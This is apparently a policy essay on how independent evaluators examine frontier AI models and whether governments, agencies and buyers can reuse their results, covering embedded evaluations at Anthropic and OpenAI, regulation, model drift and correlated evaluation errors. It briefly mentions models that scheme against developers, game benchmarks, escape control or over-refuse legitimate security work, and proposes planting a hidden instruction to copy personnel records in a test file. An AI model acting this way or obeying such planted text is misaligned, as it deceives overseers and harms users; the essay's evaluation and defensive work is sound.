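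Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some relevant information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so evaluators would see it and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions." It also says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners. The evaluators similarly work inside the company, but they have less power than bank examiners because they are there by invitation, which the company can withdraw.

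The first big test of the terms came three weeks later, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the change came from using AI to do the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

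METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate was 1.9 times using Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, and fell to 1.4 times when other developers' models were included. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

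Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It did both, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

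A reader can therefore see what METR concluded, how sure it was, and roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but can't check whether that evidence supports the conclusion. A country that accepts Common Criteria certificates is in a similar position, since it sees only a summary of the laboratory's work. But the Common Criteria members agreed on the tests beforehand, at least for products with a shared profile, while METR and Anthropic researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of what they had seen.

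*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had warned about this in September. AI companies do not make standardized safety claims that an auditor can confirm or refute, and no settled method exists for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may score well on a safety benchmark only because training taught it to do well on that benchmark. Cotra thinks the science therefore does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", and that outsiders need the evidence as well as an expert's verdict. This is the strongest argument against heavy redaction. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is legitimate, but it may make the company least willing to release the evidence most useful for developing a common method.

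### What a private report can change

The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report omitted important detail about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It said the research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

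The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it omitted how close that estimate was to the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A ministry interested only in the risk could take some comfort from the review, while one that planned to act once a developer reached its warning threshold would have learned something that was not in the public report.

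Outside review can also lead a developer to revise its work. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. The second covered changes METR expected Anthropic to make in the public report, and an appendix listed the differences between the two reviews. This is good practice, but anyone citing METR's opinion has to check which version of Anthropic's report it refers to.

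### OpenAI's four evaluators

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. The evaluators' announcements and the passages quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that the terms of these agreements differ.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
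| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; editorial control, with two restrictions |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

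OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's right to describe the limits of its work publicly is an essential part of the agreement.

Apollo's rule on conversations is more restrictive. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo cannot publish anything based on that conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This keeps unverified claims out of the reports, but the public may learn only that OpenAI would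 not confirm something.

An engineer might not speak up to evaluators. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a list of employees approved to talk to Apollo. If anyone else makes contact, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

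Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states the pilot's terms with unusual openness. Transluce's staff will study a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one used only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more access, and Transluce will report what OpenAI granted and refused. But OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models.

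That second restriction removes much of the public benefit of working inside the company. Apollo argued for embedding on the grounds that serious risks can arise in unreleased models, which Transluce cannot discuss. The unredacted findings will go beyond OpenAI's executives to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to foreign governments or hospitals.

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, thinks the four choices are good and the program is worth having. He agrees, however, that it falls short of Altman's promise. He considers Goodfire's role close to contract work, and cites The Information's report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

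Some of these arrangements have stricter payment terms than FedRAMP's. A cloud provider usually pays its assessor, while METR took no money from Anthropic and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. However, FedRAMP decides who may act as an assessor and what the assessor must examine. In these AI evaluations, the developer chooses the evaluator and controls access to its systems, and OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team. An evaluator that takes no money from the developer can still have a reason to stay on good terms with it, because the evaluator depends on it for access.

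The terms may become easier to compare because Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

### What laws and pledges require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the most demanding commitments for developers. It is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators run tests in addition to their own. They may skip the independent tests if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call lasting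 20 business days.

The exemption for similar models is a form of reuse, since the developer relies on the earlier model's evaluation. It saves repeated work when a developer makes a small update, but the developer is also the first to judge whether the new model is similar. The code does not require the European AI Office to accept an evaluator's conclusion.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to state in their reports on new models how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. California's emergency services office can designate a federal standard for reporting serious safety incidents, which developers can then follow instead of the state's requirements, but the law has no similar provision for test results.

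New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to California's law. It also relies mainly on disclosure, and does not require developers to get an outside audit before releasing a model.

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Anthropic describes it, companies pledge to use outside auditors or evaluators. The pledge does not oblige any government to accept what those evaluators find.

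No government appears to have bound itself to accept another's evaluation of an AI model. The closest provision is in the EU's AI Act, which allows assessment bodies from countries that have a suitable agreement with the EU to do the work of European ones. The provision covers products and systems the act classes as high-risk, such as some medical devices and hiring software, but not evaluations of general-purpose models like Claude or ChatGPT.

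### What agencies and other buyers receive

In April 2025, OMB told US agencies to test high-impact AI before using it. AI is high-impact when its use has serious consequences for people's rights or safety. Each agency tests the AI for its own intended use, so a developer's general results can inform the testing but cannot replace it. In December 2025, OMB told agencies buying large language models to obtain basic documents from the vendor, including its acceptable use policy and a model or system card, as well as a way to report bad answers.

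A FedRAMP certificate covers the security of a service but not the behavior of the AI model inside it. Will reports that when Perplexity earned its certification, the company promoted "source-cited answers within its certified environment." An assessor had checked how Perplexity protects that environment, but not whether the cited sources support the answers.

Suppose agency B wants to use a certified chatbot to summarize its employees' medical-leave files. If the provider replaced the model with one that invented diagnoses twice as often, the certified safeguards could still work as before. Agency B would have to discover the problem by checking summaries against real files, or hear about it from someone who had.

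The certificate is still relevant to some questions about behavior. An agent that can send email or change records does less damage if the service limits its permissions, and an investigator needs reliable logs to work out what the agent did.

A hospital has even less information, because OMB's instructions do not apply to it and it may have little power to demand documents. It can read the developer's system card and whatever METR or another evaluator has published. It may buy the model inside another company's product, which adds instructions, tools and patient data. Solaiman warned that an evaluator who tests only the model can miss the effect of this surrounding software, which can even make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. The hospital would need a test of the complete product, and she said such tests are still expensive.

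## Whether one verified AI evaluation could serve many governments and customers

A hospital that cannot afford to test a complete AI product, or a small country without its own AI institute, would benefit a lot from a test someone else had already run. How much either can safely rely on that test depends on how closely the tested model and the testers' question match its own.

### What sharing would save

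*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for sharing. It proposes that independent auditors examine the leading AI developers using confidential information, so that agencies and companies can rely on the auditors' conclusions instead of evaluating the models themselves. It estimates, with very high uncertainty, that a limited audit lasting weeks or a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one $1 million or more. If ten governments each commissioned the deeper audit, they would spend at least $10 million in total, and the developer's staff would answer many of the same questions ten times. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if demand grew. Even so, sharing an audit would save repeated work, as sharing authorizations does for cloud services.

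Computing power is a small part of the expense, at least for hacking tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested AI models on hacking tasks, with each attempt using up to 50 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000.

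People who can design such tasks are harder to find, and access to the models is harder to get. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that even the British institute cannot legally force a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys of the field that found evaluators concentrated in well-resourced places. A country with no institute and no influence over developers will often have to rely on someone else's test or go without one.

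One demanding test can also reveal capabilities that several less demanding ones miss. About 8 percent of the British institute's hacking tasks were solved only when the institute raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million. Five governments that each stopped at 10 million would all have missed those successes, and their matching results would have looked reassuring.

Developers might welcome sharing too, since *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that they would prefer some harmonization among government institutes. The paper also argues that the institutes could specialize, with one studying biological risks and another the inner workings of models. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), governments set up their network of institutes partly to promote mutual recognition of national risk assessments, though no government appears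 to have made a binding commitment to such recognition.

### Reasons to test separately

One difficulty with sharing an evaluation is that customers may need it for different purposes. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators by the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, explains that an evaluation's purpose "shapes every decision that follows." One employer screening job applicants may care most about not missing strong candidates, while another wants to filter out weak ones, so the two would need to score the same answers differently.

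*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) calls for results that let consumers, governments and business buyers rank systems by trustworthiness. But the model ranked highest for refusing hacking requests could be a poor choice for a bank's security team, because it might also refuse the team's legitimate work.

Laws also differ. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that some jurisdictions emphasize what a model can do, while others emphasize who can use it or how people oversee it. A thorough test of hacking ability does little to help a regulator decide whether hospital staff can overrule a model. Even regulators with identical laws may tolerate different amounts of risk.

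National security is probably the hardest obstacle to remove by negotiation. A government's choice of tests can reveal which attacks it fears, so it may keep its most important tests secret. It also cannot be sure that other governments will keep sharing their results. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the Trump administration asked American developers in 2026 not to give the British institute new models before release, then reversed itself. A decision in Washington could have deprived a third country of British results it relied on.

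Brundage and colleagues accept much of this. In addition to audits of developers, they want separate assessments of how organizations use the models in high-risk settings.

### The same model, tools and safeguards

An evaluation is useful to a government or customer only if it covers the model they will use. Agencies can ask a cloud provider for recent scans, but AI customers often cannot tell whether a model has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) studied nine companies that sell access to their models. Most published detailed safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model on sale was the one tested. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it several times.

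Such changes can overturn a finding. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. Although the model kept the same name, the balance between its harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, followed four models for longer. Each had to decide whether to invest in a startup, and how much, based on pitches that differed only in the founder's name and university. A year after the first test, the developers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the access route that Facchini used. The fourth was still available under the same name and still favored founders from elite universities, but only about four-fifths as strongly. The replacement models shared the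 bias to different degrees. A relying party could therefore have reused the finding that these models favor elite graduates, but not the measured size of the bias, which a legal limit would depend on.

An agent's evaluation results depend on its tools as much as on the model's version. An agent runs inside a scaffold, software that gives the model its tools and organizes its planning. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, gave five models the same general-assistant tasks in three scaffolds. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 14 percentage points between scaffolds, or by 28 once Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software fault. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only 6 points. One scaffold had different tools from the other two, so the planning method may not explain the whole gap. The exact cause hardly matters to a relying party, because its own tools will also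 differ from those used in the evaluation.

Prompting and other efforts to draw out a model's abilities have a similar effect. Starace cites an older Claude model that solved 33 percent of a set of programming problems with little such effort and 62.2 percent with more. However, Starace also cites a large study of safety tests in which changing the scaffold made little difference as long as the format of the questions stayed the same.

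Agencies set up cloud services differently too, but one agency's choice of login system does not usually affect whether the provider encrypts its disks. Giving a model a web browser can change much of what it is able to do. An evaluator should therefore list the tools the model had and state whether its safeguards were on. A test with the safeguards off estimates the worst that could happen if someone got past them, while a test with them on is closer to what an ordinary user would encounter. Members of the international network agree that evaluators should test complete systems as well as models, but AISI reports that they have not settled how.

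### The right question and a measured answer

FedRAMP's baseline specifies what every assessor of a cloud service must check. Brundage and colleagues say that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing the most advanced AI.

Governments and companies could still share some AI evaluations, because many of them want to know the same things, such as the most a model can do to help an attacker. Far fewer need to know whether a model summarizes one hospital's records correctly, and that hospital is probably the only organization that can test this properly.

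A shared evaluation should report measurements as well as a verdict. A cloud provider either encrypts a disk or does not, so a pass is informative, although agencies also want to see the remaining gaps. A model's hacking ability depends on how long it is allowed to try, so an evaluator who tested it only briefly could honestly report a pass for a model that would be dangerous with more time. The British institute warned that a model with a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million, enough to cross a threshold for dangerous ability.

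In *More compute, more capability*, for example, AISI estimated the length of hacking task that the best models had an 80 percent chance of completing, measured in hours of skilled human work. Increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. The institute recommends publishing the whole curve of scores against budget, particularly if the score is still rising when the test stops. On a test of health questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, so a single score would have lost much less information.

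### When a result expires

A FedRAMP package remains useful while the provider keeps supplying monitoring data, but AI evaluation results can go out of date much faster. Facchini found that AI providers promise between zero and six months' notice before they change or retire a model, and that providers missed their own deadlines in both cases Facchini could check. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, so an employer could still hold a valid audit after the audited model has been retired.

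The evaluator should therefore name the events that would end the result's validity, as well as a date. *R-BED* (2026) proposes a register that links each piece of evidence to the model, prompts, tools and permissions behind it, and lists a review date and the changes that would call the evidence into question. A small change might need only a note in the register, while a larger one might need a new test. This is more practical than starting again after every update, because evaluators of a frequently updated product would never catch up.

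Aviation has a stricter rule. When a company changes a software tool used to build aircraft systems, the tool loses its approval unless the company shows that the approval still holds, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026). The same rule for AI would give developers a reason to announce changes, because they would lose their approval if they stayed silent. But Brundage and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on how large a change must be to count. One workable compromise would be to rerun a small sample of the tests after each announced change and repeat the whole evaluation only if the scores changed.

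### Evidence, independence and responsibility

An agency that doubts a cloud assessment can read the package. For an AI evaluation, the equivalent would be the full record of what the model did, along with the settings and scoring rules. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to keep all of these, but outsiders often get much less. For example, Google DeepMind published a structured argument that its models were incapable of secretly working against their developer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers did not have the engineering documents that would normally support such an argument.

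Brundage and colleagues propose giving full audit reports to company boards and some regulators, and summaries or redacted versions to everyone else. This is partly sensible for hacking tests, since a complete record of a successful attack shows others how to repeat it. But foreign governments and hospitals, which depend most on tests done by others, would probably get only a summary or redacted version.

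The evaluator also has to be able to report results the developer dislikes. A cloud assessor that loses one client can look for another among hundreds, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models. In other professions, auditors treat a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of their fees as a threat to their independence, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below that level. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) considers a fund that would separate payers from evaluators. A fund would not secure access to the models, however. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or competitive use in ways that might discourage outside tests.

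Finally, someone must answer for mistakes. Responsibility is less clear for AI than for a federal cloud service, where an official formally accepts the risk. An employer answers for its hiring decisions, as Facchini points out, but the developer controls when the model changes. Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to take responsibility for each audit, including subcontractors' work, and an oversight body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They cite evidence that financial audits improved when the lead auditor had to sign them. These measures would not guarantee compensation across borders. A bank that relied on a foreign government's faulty test would probably struggle to recover its losses, so it should decide beforehand how much it is willing to risk on the result.

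### One report, three readers

An invented example shows how much of an evaluation other governments and customers could reuse. An independent evaluator spends six weeks testing whether a new model can attack computer systems. The evaluator switches off the safeguards, gives the model a command line and sets it 100 private tasks, ten times each. The model succeeds in 5 percent of attempts with a budget of 2 million tokens, 17.5 percent with 10 million and 30 percent with 50 million. These figures follow the pattern the British institute reported, in which each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. The evaluator's own threshold for concern is 33 percent, so the model passes.

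A foreign AI institute, a US civilian agency and a bank all receive the report.

| Reader | Decision it faces | What it can take | What it must still test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign AI institute | Whether to warn its government | The success rates and how they rise with the budget | Attacks on equipment used in its own country; safeguards in its own languages |
| US civilian agency | Whether staff may use the model to repair software | How much damage the model could do if someone misdirected it | The model in the agency's own setup, with its permissions and logs |
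| Bank | How to prepare for attackers, and whether to use the model for programming | Roughly what a capable attacker could achieve, and at what cost | Its own defenses; the security of the code that the model writes |

The institute's government wants a warning once a model succeeds in 20 percent of attempts, so it can't rely on the evaluator's pass, but it can use the measurements. If the pattern holds between the tested budgets, the model crosses 20 percent at about 14 million tokens. The institute can warn its government without repeating a thousand attempts, though it should repeat a few dozen if the developer gives it access. It should then test what the evaluator left out, such as attacks on the control systems of its country's power stations. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a simulated industrial control system that AISI, the British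 institute, has built for this kind of test, along with a simulated company network.

The agency learns that the model is skilled at hacking, which is a good reason to limit what it can access, but not whether it would misbehave while repairing software. To test that, staff should plant a hidden instruction in a test file, such as one to copy personnel records to an outside address, and see whether the model follows it, whether the permissions block the copying and whether the logs record the attempt. The agency can rely on the service's FedRAMP certification for the security of its data.

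The bank can calculate that, at $10 for a long attempt and a 30 percent success rate, each success costs an attacker about $33 in computing power, so it should not count on expense to deter anyone. Its own network may be easier or harder to attack than the evaluator's tasks, and the bank would have to test that network to find out. The report also does not cover whether the model writes secure code. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function passed every test with one Claude model and failed a security test the next day. The researchers suspected an unannounced change by the provider, though ordinary variation in the model's answers might also explain the failure. Either way, the bank needs tests it can rerun on its own code.

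### When evaluations share an error

All three readers also inherit the evaluator's mistakes. Suppose an evaluation misses a real danger with probability *p*. If two evaluations are independent, the chance that both miss it is *p* × *p*. If they tend to fail together, the chance is higher:

*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the two evaluations always miss together. The added term is the covariance of the misses, which is the amount by which the chance of a joint miss exceeds the chance if they were independent. The following numbers are illustrative and assume that each evaluation misses the danger one time in five (*p* = 0.2).

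| Evaluations | Correlation *r* | Chance that every evaluation misses the danger |
|---|---|---|
| One | Not applicable | 0.20 |
| Two | 0 | 0.04 |
| Two | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Two | 1 | 0.20 |

A second evaluation cuts the risk by four-fifths if it is independent of the first, but by only two-fifths, for the same money, if the two have a correlation of 0.5.

If ten governments rely on one evaluation, each has a 20 percent chance of missing a danger, the same as if it ran its own test of equal quality, but if one misses it, all ten do. If they ran ten independent tests, the chance that all would miss it is about one in ten million, so at least one government could almost certainly warn the others. Separate testing therefore protects a country much better than sharing does, provided the others pass on their warnings. But it also produces more false alarms, because if each test had a 5 percent chance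 of a false alarm, at least one of the ten would raise one about 40 percent of the time.

The formula can also compare one demanding test with two ordinary ones. Suppose that pooling money and experts halves the demanding test's chance of a miss, to 0.1. It is then better than two ordinary tests only if the correlation between those two is above 0.375.

Nobody appears to have measured this correlation for tests of dangerous abilities. The nearest evidence concerns the AI models that many evaluators use in place of humans to grade answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be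 wrong on fewer than one. Kohli calculated that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would never raise that number above about 2.6.

The 0.39 figure shows that graders can come from different companies and still not be independent. It is not an estimate for two government institutes, because grading sentences is very different from testing for dangerous abilities. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) adds that averaging does not remove an error shared by every evaluator, and that such an error cannot be detected from their scores.

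Two institutes can lower the correlation by writing their own tasks, using different software and having people check a sample of the grades. They could then measure the remaining correlation by running both evaluations on models with planted flaws. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends a similar measurement for software checkers, reported separately for each kind of flaw, because two checkers may fail independently on one kind and together on another.

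### Three ways to share

Under **full mutual recognition**, a government would accept another's verdict as its own. This would most help a country with no evaluators, which would get a competent answer quickly and at almost no cost. National accreditation bodies, which check that laboratories and certifiers are competent, already recognize one another through international arrangements, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) counts membership in these as part of a country's capacity for cross-border cooperation on AI. But a competent laboratory can still run the wrong test. In the invented example, a government that accepted the evaluator's pass would never have learned that the model had crossed its own threshold, and it would have had no staff of its own who might notice an error.

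Under **shared evidence with local decisions**, each relying party would read the same evaluator's results and draw its own conclusion, as agencies do with a cloud package. This suits a young science because governments do not have to agree on a threshold or even on what a score means, and a skeptical reader may find a fault the evaluator missed. It fails when the reader lacks the expertise to judge the evidence, as the machine shop did with its cloud provider's body of evidence. Developers would also have to show confidential material to many more people, and would probably redact more of it.

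With a **common core test and local additions**, governments would agree on one set of measurements, and each would test separately for anything else it needed. Medical device regulators already audit factories this way, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* recommends modular safety arguments that developers can adapt to each jurisdiction. The best argument for this design is that the additions would not only answer local questions but might also catch a danger that the core missed, because different people write them.

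The main weakness is the core, because many governments are slow to agree and a fixed test goes out of date quickly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models may score higher on tests whose contents they saw in training, and that a test stops being useful once all the best models do well on it. The members would have to keep the tasks secret and replace them often, while trusting one another with the answers. The additions could also multiply until developers again faced ten full evaluations.

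A common core looks most promising for abilities such as hacking, where many parties need the same measurement and a computer can check whether an attack worked. It would be premature for questions such as whether a model deceives its users, because experts do not yet agree on how to test for that. Governments would do better there to share evidence and keep using different methods. A core would be easier to start with two countries than with ten. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).
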